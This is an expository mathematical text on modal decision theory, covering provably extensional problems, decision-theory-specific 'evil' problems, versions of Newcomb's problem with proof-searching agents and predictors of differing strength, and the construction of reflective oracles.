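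Fallenstein made the distinction precise. A modal decision problem is a universe described by formulas that state when each payoff occurs, with a slot for an agent's action. A modal decision theory, such as the payoff-searching agent, is an agent with a slot for the universe, and its formulas can refer to the universe only inside boxes. Whenever we combine a theory with a problem, the fixed-point theorem of GL determines one action and one payoff.

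A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. It is provably extensional if GL proves this:

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a and b stand for the actions of two agents, and P gives the resulting payoff. The condition always holds if P refers to the action only outside boxes, because the formula is then a truth of ordinary propositional logic. Newcomb's problem is therefore provably extensional when Omega runs the agent. When Omega searches for a proof, the payoff depends on □a, and two sentences can have the same truth value even though PA proves only one of them.

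### A problem built against one decision theory

No modal decision theory does best on every problem, even among those that are provably extensional. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, drnickbone, made the argument in words, and Fallenstein turned it into a theorem of provability logic. For any modal decision theory T, T's "evil" problem is a universe that pays $5 to an agent that does what T does in that universe, and $10 to an agent that does anything else.

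The definition is circular, but the fixed-point theorem supplies a closed formula B that describes T's action. The universe only has to compare the agent's action with B. This comparison refers to the agent's action outside provability operators, so the problem is provably extensional. T gets $5, while an agent that always takes some other action gets $10.

Setting up this problem requires no oracle, because an ordinary program can evaluate B. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, makes a similar point about decision theories in general. In Skalse's example, an agent chooses between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if theory XDT permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. Followers of XDT get $1,000 less than they could have had if it recommends the transparent box, and nothing if it recommends the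 opaque one. The person who fills the boxes must be able to compute what XDT recommends, but doesn't need to predict the agent or know which theory the agent follows.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. drnickbone described a version with ten boxes in which Omega puts the prize in the box that a follower of the theory is least likely to take. A follower then has at most a 10% chance of winning, while anyone else who can work out those probabilities can take the right box.

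The payoff-searching agent fails on its own evil problem. Suppose it can go left or right, and tries left first for each payoff.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using PA | left, $5 | right, $5 | left, $5 | left, $5 |
| Agent using PA+2 | left, $5 | left, $10 | left, $5 | right, $10 |

The agent that uses PA settles on left, so the universe pays $10 for going right. A second payoff-searching agent, which uses PA+2, gets this $10 because it ignores worlds 0 and 1, and the first agent always goes left from world 2 onward. But the second agent has an evil problem of its own, in which it gets only $5.

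### Is the evil problem a fair test?

Whether the agent using PA has made a mistake depends on what we compare it with. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes between replacing an agent with a different one and supposing that the same agent had acted differently. A different agent could have got $10 in the evil problem. But if the agent using PA had gone right, B would have described that choice instead, and the agent would still have got $5. PA proves that the agent gets $5 whether it goes left or right.

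Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), suggests in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* that a problem is fair if each action implies at least one outcome and the agent can prove these implications. The evil problem even meets this condition, and the agent does as well as its possible actions allow. The proof-searching version of Newcomb's problem doesn't meet it, because if the agent tries one-boxing first, PA proves no payoff for either action.

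Skalse considers a related defence. If a follower of XDT and a follower of another theory both know which theory they follow, they will have different beliefs about what they are going to do. They may therefore face different decision problems, even if the boxes in front of them are identical. However, this defence also rules out some familiar comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where agents that can predict their own choices will disagree about what the opaque box contains.

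### Enough axioms for any one extensional problem

The agent using PA+2 did well in the evil problem because its axioms settled what the universe rewards. This works in general. For every provably extensional problem there is a number n such that the payoff-searching agent gets the best payoff available to any modal agent, if it searches for proofs in PA+n or any higher PA+m. The proof has four steps:

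1. In an extensional problem, each action has one true payoff. An agent that always takes the action gets this payoff, and so does every other agent that takes it.
2. "Always taking this action yields this payoff" is a closed formula. There are finitely many actions, so some PA+n proves the true formula for each of them.
3. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA+n also proves that the payoff-searching agent would get the same payoff if it took the action.
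4. The agent's search therefore stops at the best available payoff, if it hasn't stopped already. PA+n is sound if PA is, so the implication that stops the search is true and the agent receives the payoff it names. No agent can get more than the best available payoff, so the search cannot have stopped at a higher one.

Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran first proved a result like this for agents with a limit on proof length, during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, they compared the agent with other agents because this seemed easier to analyse than comparing its possible actions. Fallenstein's first version for modal agents gave the agent the true payoffs as an extra axiom, so each problem needed a different axiom. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that a strong enough consistency axiom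 always suffices, according to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

For every problem, some n works, but which n depends on the problem. An agent must use a particular PA+n, and its evil problem then requires a higher n. The theorem also gives the designer no way to choose n without knowing which problem the agent will face.

Christiano suggested a stronger version, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves. Let T be any modal decision theory. If the payoff-searching agent uses a sound system that proves what T does in a given extensional problem and what payoff T gets, then the agent does at least as well as T. The agent doesn't need to know what every action yields.

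Suppose the system proves that T goes right and gets $10. By extensionality, it also proves that the payoff-searching agent gets $10 if it goes right. The agent's search will therefore find a proof of that implication unless it stops earlier, in which case the agent gets at least $10. According to the post's comments, the result should also hold for agents that play chicken explicitly.

The proof-searching version of Newcomb's problem shows why Christiano's version needs extensionality. PA proves that a constant agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. If the problem were provably extensional, PA would also prove that the payoff-searching agent gets $1,000,000 by taking one box, and the agent would do so. But the constant agent gets the money because PA proves what it does, and PA cannot prove what the payoff-searching agent does.

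### When the universe rewards a proof

When the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent, better axioms help the agent only sometimes. In an example by Fallenstein, the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Taking the $5 bill always yields $5. Taking the $10 bill yields $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields nothing. If PA is sound, an agent that takes the $10 bill always gets $10.

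The payoff-searching agent still takes the 5. If it tries the 10 first, it takes the 10 only at world 0, where every boxed formula holds, including "PA proves that the agent won't take the 10". The payoff there is $0, so PA proves that taking the 10 yields nothing, and the agent takes the 5 from world 1 onward. Unlike in the proof-searching Newcomb problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action here, so there is no sign of the error in its proofs.

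With PA+1, the agent ignores world 0. If it tries the $10 first, it takes the $10 at every world. But if it tries the $5 first, it settles on the $5 with any PA+n, because it takes the $5 at every world below the first one where it takes the $10.

An example by Patrick LaVictoire shows that no choice of axioms or search order can solve the problem in general. It uses two universes, in which an agent can go left or right:

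- Universe 1 pays $10 if PA proves that the agent goes left, and nothing if not.
- Universe 2 pays $10 if PA proves that the agent goes right, and nothing if not.

An agent that always goes left wins in universe 1, and one that always goes right wins in universe 2. But no modal decision theory wins in both, even though its formulas can refer to the universe it is in. To win in universe 1, it must go left at every world, since PA proves only what holds at every world, and to win in universe 2, it must go right at every world. At world 0, however, all its boxed formulas hold in both universes, so it acts the same way in both.

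If the payoff-searching agent tries left first, it goes left at every world in universe 1 and gets $10. In universe 2, it goes left at worlds 0 and 1 and right from world 2 onward. The agent actually goes right in universe 2, but it gets nothing because PA cannot prove that it does.

A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that if both universes used PA+100 instead of PA, an agent could win in both by doing one thing if a proof search succeeds and another if it fails. This doesn't work for modal decision theories. A universe that uses PA+100 ignores what the agent does below world 100, so both universes pay $10 at every world up to and including world 100. The agent therefore can't tell them apart and acts the same way in both at world 100, but to win in both it would have to go left there in one and right in the other.

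## Stronger axioms against a stronger oracle

When Omega and the agent both search for proofs in PA, neither has an advantage. But if Omega has stronger axioms and the agent has more computing power, the extra computing power can leave the agent poorer.

In April 2010, Gary Drescher described an example that became known as "agent simulates predictor". Omega predicts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, without running it, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate Omega in full. The agent therefore works out the prediction before choosing and treats it as fixed. Whatever the prediction is, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent two-boxes. Omega can follow this reasoning without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that predictably took one box would get $1,000,000.

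Slepnev turned this into a problem about proofs in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). In a comment there, Drescher credits Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that pose a similar problem. Slepnev's agent finds every proof of at most M symbols in a system S and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Omega searches only proofs of at most N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, but its system has an extra axiom that S is consistent. Omega can reason as follows:

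1. The agent has time to simulate Omega, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X. It will then prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + 1,000.
2. If the agent still takes one box, it must have found another proof, which says that one-boxing yields at least X + 1,000.
3. S can also prove that the agent takes one box, by running it. S would then prove two different payoffs and be inconsistent.
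4. S is consistent, so the agent takes both boxes.

One commenter objected that the problem leaves undefined what Omega does if it finds no proof either way. In later versions, Omega leaves the opaque box empty in that case.

### A length limit on one side

Slepnev also devised a version in which only one search has a length limit, and Patrick LaVictoire wrote it up with a second case that turns out better for the agent. In both cases, one party searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, and the other searches all PA proofs. The ZFC searcher has stronger axioms, because ZFC proves that PA is sound, but the PA searcher has more computing power, because it may need a halting oracle to learn that its search will fail. The agent searches ZFC proofs in one case and PA proofs in the other.

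Both results use a lemma. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a proof of about log N symbols that A halts within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about log N symbols of

A() = 1 ↔ □[A() = 1].

The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The left-to-right direction holds because writing out each step of A's run gives a PA proof of what A returns.

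LaVictoire estimated that the length of the PA proof would be proportional to N. A commenter pointed out that it grows faster if we count symbols. A Turing machine that has run for t steps may have about t symbols on its tape, so the obvious proof, which writes out the tape after every step, takes on the order of N² symbols. The commenter wasn't sure of the exact length but expected it to be polynomial in N. The lemma still holds, because the ZFC proof doesn't have to include the PA proof. It needs only the general theorem that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence.

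A program that checks every ZFC proof of at most N symbols runs for far more than N steps, perhaps 50^N. But a ZFC formula of about log N symbols can express that number, so the equivalence still has a proof of about log N symbols.

### When the agent trusts the predictor

In the first case, the payoff-searching agent uses ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, and takes both boxes if it finds nothing. Omega goes through all PA proofs until it finds one that the agent takes one box or one that it takes both, and fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. For large enough N, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000:

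1. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. It therefore has short proofs that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. Their length grows only with log N, so the agent's search covers them when N is large.
2. Suppose the agent first found a proof of some other payoff for an action, for example that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. It would take both boxes. ZFC could prove this by running the agent, and so would prove that the agent gets $1,001,000. By step 1, it would also prove that the agent gets $1,000, and ZFC would be inconsistent.
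3. The agent therefore stops at the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. PA proves this by running the agent, so Omega fills the box.

LaVictoire's version of step 2 is that ZFC cannot prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the agent takes one box and ZFC can prove this by tracing the agent's computation. The implication "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000" then has a provably false antecedent, so ZFC proves it too. The argument shows only that every such proof has more than N symbols. The length limit therefore keeps the agent from finding one of these proofs, which would make it take both boxes.

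Step 2 requires only that ZFC is consistent. The agent's search is finite, so ZFC can verify its result whether it succeeds or fails.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

The second case swaps the two roles. Omega now searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds no proof about the agent. The payoff-searching agent searches all PA proofs and uses a halting oracle to determine when a search will fail.

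Omega's search is finite, so PA proves that the box is full if it is full, and that it is empty if it is empty. There are two possibilities:

- **The box is full.** PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, since one-boxing yields only $1,000,000. An agent that tried one-boxing first would then take one box, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent takes both boxes.
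- **The box is empty.** PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent would stop earlier only if PA proved a wrong payoff for some action. PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take this action, while the agent took it. So the agent again takes both boxes.

Both arguments rely on the soundness of PA, which ZFC proves. ZFC can therefore prove that the agent takes both boxes, and the proof doesn't have to determine first what Omega does. The proof has about log N symbols, so Omega finds it when N is large. If ZFC is consistent, there is no proof that the agent takes one box. Omega leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

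### Two oracles instead of a length limit

Jessica Taylor came up with a version that has no limit on proof length, and LaVictoire wrote it up. One party has a halting oracle and searches all proofs in ZFC. The other has a second-level oracle and searches all proofs in PA+Π1, which is PA with every true Π1 sentence added as an axiom.

If ZFC is consistent, PA+Π1 proves some sentences that ZFC doesn't. One example is the sentence "ZFC is consistent", which is then a true Π1 sentence and so an axiom of PA+Π1. ZFC has stronger axioms in a different sense, because it proves that everything PA+Π1 proves is true.

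The lemma for this version is about sentences built from Π1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not", which are called propositional combinations of Π1 sentences. If φ is one of these, then

ZFC ⊢ φ ↔ □φ, where □ here means provability in PA+Π1.

From right to left, ZFC proves that the axioms of PA are true, and the added axioms are true by definition. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem of PA+Π1 is true. The other direction has four steps:

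1. Rewrite φ as a series of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a list of Π1 sentences and negated Π1 sentences, joined by "and".
2. If φ is true, at least one of these alternatives is true, and so is every sentence in its list.
3. Each Π1 sentence in the list is an axiom of PA+Π1. Each negated Π1 sentence is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, "some number is a counterexample", and PA proves it by checking that number.
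4. PA+Π1 therefore proves the whole alternative, and hence φ.

For example, let φ be "program M runs forever or program K halts". If M runs forever, that fact is an axiom of PA+Π1. If K halts, its run can be written out as a proof in PA. ZFC may not be able to prove either fact, but it can prove that if φ is true, PA+Π1 proves φ.

The negation of φ is also a propositional combination of Π1 sentences, so PA+Π1 always proves either φ or its negation.

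### Trusting a second-level oracle

In the third case, the payoff-searching agent uses ZFC and a halting oracle, and Omega uses PA+Π1 and a second-level oracle. The agent asks at most eight questions about whether ZFC proves a certain implication. Each "yes" is a Σ1 fact and each "no" is a Π1 fact, so the sentence "the agent takes one box" is a propositional combination of Π1 sentences. By the lemma, ZFC proves that Omega fills the opaque box exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000.

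As in the first case, the agent also has to avoid stopping earlier at a wrong payoff. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, as LaVictoire's argument does, isn't enough here. ZFC can prove that an unlimited search succeeded, but it may be unable to prove that one failed, so it can't always prove what the agent does.

To see what can go wrong, let T be ZFC plus the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is T. Suppose the agent uses T and tries one-boxing first for each payoff.

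1. T proves that T itself is inconsistent, and hence that T proves every sentence. This includes the first implication on the agent's list, "one-boxing yields $1,001,000". So T proves that the agent takes one box.
2. T then proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, because it has ruled out two-boxing.
3. T doesn't prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. It proves that the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 for it, so a second payoff would make T inconsistent.
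4. The agent's first search fails and its second succeeds, so it takes both boxes. Omega predicts this correctly, and the agent gets $1,000.

If ZFC proves no false Σ1 sentence, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If the agent stopped at a wrong payoff for some action, ZFC would prove that the agent doesn't take that action and that the search for that payoff succeeds. ZFC would then prove that an earlier search had succeeded, which is a false Σ1 sentence.

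ZFC cannot prove that this agent takes one box, because such a proof would also show that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and the agent would take both boxes. PA+Π1 can prove it, because its axioms include the true Π1 sentences expressing that ZFC has no proof of any higher payoff. Omega therefore knows that the agent takes one box, although the agent's own axioms don't imply it.

### Simulating a weaker oracle

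In the fourth case, the payoff-searching agent uses PA+Π1 and a second-level oracle, while Omega has only ZFC and a halting oracle. Omega fills the opaque box if ZFC proves that the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

The lemma covers Omega's action here, but not the agent's. "Omega fills the box" is a Σ1 sentence, since it means that a certain ZFC proof exists, and "Omega leaves the box empty" is a Π1 sentence. PA+Π1 therefore proves whichever of the two is true, and ZFC proves that PA+Π1 does so. The agent's action depends on facts about what PA+Π1 proves, and such facts are generally not propositional combinations of Π1 sentences.

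The rest of the argument is the same as in the second case, with PA+Π1 in place of PA. If PA+Π1 proves that the opaque box is full, the agent takes both boxes to get $1,001,000, and if it proves that the box is empty, the agent takes both to get $1,000. The agent doesn't stop at a wrong payoff, because PA+Π1 would have to prove something false, and ZFC proves that it never does. So ZFC proves that the agent takes both boxes. If ZFC is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the agent takes one box, so the opaque box stays empty.

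### The four cases compared

| Case | Agent's means | Omega's means | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, no oracle | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 2. Agent simulates predictor | All PA proofs, halting oracle | ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, no oracle | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| 3. Agent trusts predictor | All ZFC proofs, halting oracle | All PA+Π1 proofs, second-level oracle | One box | $1,000,000 |
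| 4. Agent simulates predictor | All PA+Π1 proofs, second-level oracle | All ZFC proofs, halting oracle | Two boxes | $1,000 |

Omega predicts correctly in all four cases, although its oracle is one level below the agent's in cases 2 and 4. This is compatible with the earlier result that a predictor needs a second-level oracle to predict every agent of the type in case 4 in every universe. Here Omega only has to predict one agent in one universe, and ZFC is strong enough to prove that this agent takes both boxes whatever the opaque box contains. An agent with a second-level oracle could compute Omega's prediction and do the opposite, but the payoff-searching agent isn't built to do that.

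The payoff depends on what the agent can deduce about Omega. In cases 1 and 3, the agent's axioms imply that the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box, and the agent doesn't find out in advance which of these will happen. In cases 2 and 4, its axioms settle that the box is empty, so it treats the money as already lost. (When both parties use PA alone, the agent's axioms imply neither.)

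### Is the agent right to take both boxes?

One could argue that the agent is right to two-box in case 2 and take the extra $1,000. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that Omega's predictions are reliable.

The reply is that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000, although an agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000. If the agent were merely uncertain about Omega, we would expect PA to prove neither payoff. If PA could prove that the agent doesn't one-box, it would prove both payoffs, and we would learn nothing from the proofs about what one-boxing would yield.

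Case 4 gives a further reason to doubt the argument. The agent takes both boxes even though it knows that Omega's system is consistent, since the consistency of ZFC is one of the axioms of PA+Π1.

Even complete trust in ZFC doesn't help an agent that can compute the prediction. Suppose we give the agent in case 2 a stronger system S, which is PA plus the axiom "if ZFC proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ of arithmetic. Omega still searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols.

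- If Omega found a proof that the agent takes one box, S would prove this too. S would then prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent would take both boxes, and ZFC would have proved something false.
- If Omega found a proof that the agent takes both boxes, S would prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent would take one box, and ZFC would again have proved something false.

If ZFC is sound, Omega therefore finds neither proof and leaves the box empty. S runs Omega and proves that the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000. The agent now trusts Omega's axioms completely, but it can still work out what is in the box before it chooses.

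In this example, Omega no longer has the advantage that let it predict the agent, because ZFC doesn't prove that S is consistent. A comment under *Example decision theory problem* calls this advantage unfair, and says the agent couldn't have an equivalent axiom about Omega without making both systems inconsistent. Suppose S and T are systems whose axioms a program can list, and each proves the other consistent. S can prove that if S were inconsistent, T would prove this by exhibiting the contradiction. Since T also proves that S is consistent, T would then be inconsistent. But S proves that T is consistent, so S proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to T.

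ZFC and PA+Π1 prove each other consistent, but this argument does not apply to them because no program can list the axioms of PA+Π1. ZFC cannot prove that its own consistency is one of those axioms.

### Is the problem fair?

Chris Leong raised the question of fairness in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2019). The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, states that no algorithm does well on every problem. For instance, a problem could punish every agent except those that choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. In that paper, Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. Leong agrees, but doubts that this defence covers agent simulates predictor, where Omega may be wrong about an agent whose algorithm is too complex.

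Cases 3 and 4 make this doubt precise. In case 3, Omega is right about every agent whose action is a propositional combination of Π1 sentences. Among these agents, the payoff depends only on the action, so the problem is extensional. Case 4 instead rewards provable one-boxing, as the problem did when Omega searched for proofs in PA. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that takes one box exactly when ZFC is consistent gets $0 in both case 2 and case 4.

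One reply to Leong lists three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games written as decision trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. It calls them basically equivalent and says that the "agent simulates predictor" problem doesn't translate into any of them. It also says that nobody had found a fair class for ordinary programs without oracles.

Other replies defend the problem. One holds that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and traces this problem to a bargaining game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows the other player is a powerful predictor can safely write 9, because the predictor will foresee this and write 1. Leong answers that real situations can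 be unfair too, and that in some games other players have reason to remove anyone who becomes too rational.

Another reply is to consider a long series of these problems, in which Omega learns from earlier rounds. If the agent keeps following a policy, Omega eventually learns to predict it, whatever the agent's source code. Only the policy then matters, as in an ordinary fair problem. But this changes the problem, because in the four cases Omega has to predict a single choice from the agent's code.

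Leong suspected that an agent that did well on this problem would have to do badly on others. In reply, someone proposed combining two decision theories, one for this kind of problem and one for the rest, with a first step that identifies the problem and picks the theory. For this to work, the agent would have to choose a theory without first computing Omega's prediction, and Omega would have to be able to follow the process.

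### Deciding before the prediction is known

Most of the proposed remedies let the agent commit early. A commenter on Slepnev's post asks what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than a certain length would earn it at most $1,000. It could then act on a shorter proof that it would get $1,000,000. Slepnev's agent can't do this because it has no way to ignore a proof it has found.

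In a simpler problem, Omega runs the agent for N steps and predicts two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has no difficulty when N is reasonably large, since it asks its oracle a few questions and stops. An agent without an oracle can fail even when N is huge. If N is a random number, Omega's code needs about log₂ N bits to specify it, and any proof about the universe has to include that code. Checking every string of that length takes about N steps or more, so the agent runs out of time.

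When N has a short definition, such as a tower of exponentials, the agent can succeed by tracking its own running time. One such agent is adapted from *A model of UDT without proof limits*. When the agent in that post finds a proof of L symbols about an action's payoff, it searches about 10^L more steps for a proof that it won't take the action, and takes the action if it finds one. This protects it from spurious proofs. The adapted agent also counts its steps, so it can prove that it will finish before Omega's limit.

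Nesov proposed applying the chicken rule to Omega's prediction, in a setup where Omega fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent first searches briefly for a proof that Omega will predict one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. If Omega's system is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because the prediction would then be false. Other commenters objected that a long enough search would simulate Omega and reveal its prediction. Nesov answered that the agent must stop well before that point and act on an early proof that Omega's prediction depends on the agent's choice.

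Alex Mennen's approach also has the agent settle its choice early enough for Omega to simulate it. For the harder case where Omega has stronger axioms as well as more computing power, Mennen's agent assigns probabilities to logical claims it can't prove, such as the consistency of those axioms. But the agent might reason that it would take both boxes only if the axioms were inconsistent. In that case Omega might fill the box regardless, so two-boxing would seem to yield $1,001,000. Mennen had no proof that the agent avoids this mistake. The agent also needs changes for problems where it must choose a box early and output a full simulation of Omega later. Mennen suggested deciding the two parts of the output separately, but had no fixed method for dividing the output.

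*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017) describes an agent that chooses a policy early and does most of its thinking afterwards. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs. It first runs the inductor for a short time f(n), such as log n, and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for a much longer time, n, and the policy determines how the agent acts on what it has learned.

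Omega also has an inductor and runs it for a time between f(n) and n, so it can follow the agent's choice of policy but not all of its later thinking. Suppose Omega fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't know Omega's prediction, but it can tell that the prediction will depend on the policy. Its best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the best policy is to always take one box. Omega's predictions become reliable only as n grows, so the agent isn't guaranteed $1,000,000 in any particular round.

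abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick", since it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, its beliefs are too poor to choose well, and if it waits too long, it learns the prediction first. In a comment under the post, Martín Soto argues that no general solution to this trade-off exists, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it will be better off ignoring.

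A proof-searching agent can't easily copy this method. Suppose Omega searches in PA+1 for a proof that the agent takes one box, and the agent searches in PA with a much higher proof-length limit. If the agent always stopped early, it could prove that Omega would find a proof that it one-boxes, and it would get $1,000,000. But an agent that sometimes benefits from thinking longer needs to recognise when to stop. It would have to stop early enough for Omega to prove what it does, but only after checking that Omega reaches no false conclusions within Omega's limit. The length-limited form of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions.

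## Reflective oracles: predicting machines that use the same oracle

A player can do the opposite of any definite prediction that it can compute, and two players with the same halting oracle may run each other forever. A reflective oracle avoids both problems by answering questions about probabilities without running the players, and by answering some of these questions at random. In *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, jessicata (2015) credits the idea to a comment by Paul Christiano. Fallenstein and colleagues developed it into a theory of how players with a reflective oracle choose.

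### The definition

The machines in this theory are programs that can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and call the oracle O. A query (M, p) is the question of whether M returns 1 with probability above p. Here M is a machine that returns 0 or 1 and halts with probability 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. M may itself call O.

The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

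- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, returning 1 with any probability. Each call is independent, so in this case two identical calls can return different answers.

Each oracle answer only compares M's probability of returning 1 with p, but a predictor can find that probability to any precision by binary search. Suppose the probability is 0.3. The queries with p = 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 return 0, 1 and 0, so the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/8. Twenty queries narrow the interval to a width of less than a millionth. The search uses M's code but never runs M, so it finishes even if M queries the oracle about the predictor.

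### The liar machine

The contrary agent becomes a machine L that asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

L() = 1 − O(L, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. L then returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is less than 1/2, L returns 1 with probability above 1/2. A reflective oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, so x = 1, which is a contradiction.
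- If x is greater than 1/2, L returns 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then answer 0 with certainty, so x = 0, which is also a contradiction.

The only remaining value, x = 1/2, works because L then returns 1 with probability exactly equal to the threshold, where the oracle may randomise. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must give this answer. If the threshold is 0.9 instead of 1/2, then by the same argument the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.1 and the machine returns 1 with probability 0.9.

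A predictor with the same oracle can find out that L returns 1 with probability 1/2, since O(L, 0.49) is always 1 and O(L, 0.51) is always 0. It cannot predict what L will return on a particular run. The reflective oracle handles the contrary agent by predicting the probability of each action rather than the action itself.

For some machines, reflectivity allows more than one answer. *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* gives the example of a machine T that returns the oracle's answer about itself, T() = O(T, 1/2). The oracle can answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and each of these probabilities is consistent with how T then behaves. A predictor therefore needs the same reflective oracle as its subject. If the predictor's oracle always answers 0 about T and T's own oracle always answers 1, the prediction is wrong.

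### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also prove the stronger result that, however we fix the answers to some queries, there is an oracle that gives those answers and meets the two conditions on all other queries. An oracle that meets the conditions on a set R of queries is called "reflective on R".

The proof starts from a guess, which consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list contains a number query(M, p) for each query, the supposed probability that the oracle answers 1. The other contains a number eval(M) for each machine, the supposed probability that M returns 1. The numbers in a guess may be inconsistent with each other, so we correct them as follows:

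1. The new query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is greater than p, and 0 if it is less. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
2. The new eval(M) depends on M's first step. If M halts, it is M's output. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes machine N, it is eval(N). If M flips a coin, it is the average of eval for the two machines that M might become, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If M calls the oracle, it is the same kind of average, weighted by the value of query.

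A guess is a fixed point if it counts as a correction of itself. At a fixed point, the query numbers describe a reflective oracle, and if M halts with probability 1, eval(M) is the true probability that M returns 1.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point under three conditions. The possible guesses must form a compact convex set, which they do because every number lies between 0 and 1. The corrections of each guess must form a non-empty convex set. Finally, if a sequence of guesses converges and so do their corrections, the limit of the corrections must be a correction of the limit of the guesses.

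The last condition would fail if the oracle had to give a definite answer at equality. For the liar machine, query(L, 1/2) would jump from 0 to 1 as eval(L) passed 1/2 and would never equal 1 − eval(L). If every probability is allowed at equality, both can equal 1/2 when eval(L) = 1/2.

### Getting the answers from a game

This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle's answers. For some finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues find the answers from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The machines must call the oracle only on queries in the set, and at most B times in one run. A set of n queries then gives a game with n(2B + 1) players, who each play 0 or 1.

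For the liar machine's single query, n and B are both 1, so there are three players:

- The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy player plays 0, and nothing otherwise.
- The copy player gets 1 if it plays the same as the auxiliary player.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 if it plays the same as the main player and the copy player doesn't.

Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability q, and the copy player with probability c. The auxiliary player expects (1 − q)c from playing 0 and q(1 − c) from playing 1. If it strictly preferred one of these, the copy player would match it, and the auxiliary player would then get nothing from that choice. The two amounts are therefore equal at equilibrium, so c = q. The main player then expects 1 − q from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0, so q must be 1/2, which is the oracle's answer about L.

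The game needs a copy player because the main player's payoff cannot depend directly on how often that player plays 1. If a machine makes several calls, more copies supply the independent answers. Any method for finding Nash equilibria therefore also finds reflective answers for such a set of queries.

### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that works out what happens if the agent takes action a, and let u be the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent can't safely estimate the value of an action by running W many times, because W may contain other agents that are doing the same. Instead, define a machine

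E() = flip((u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2),

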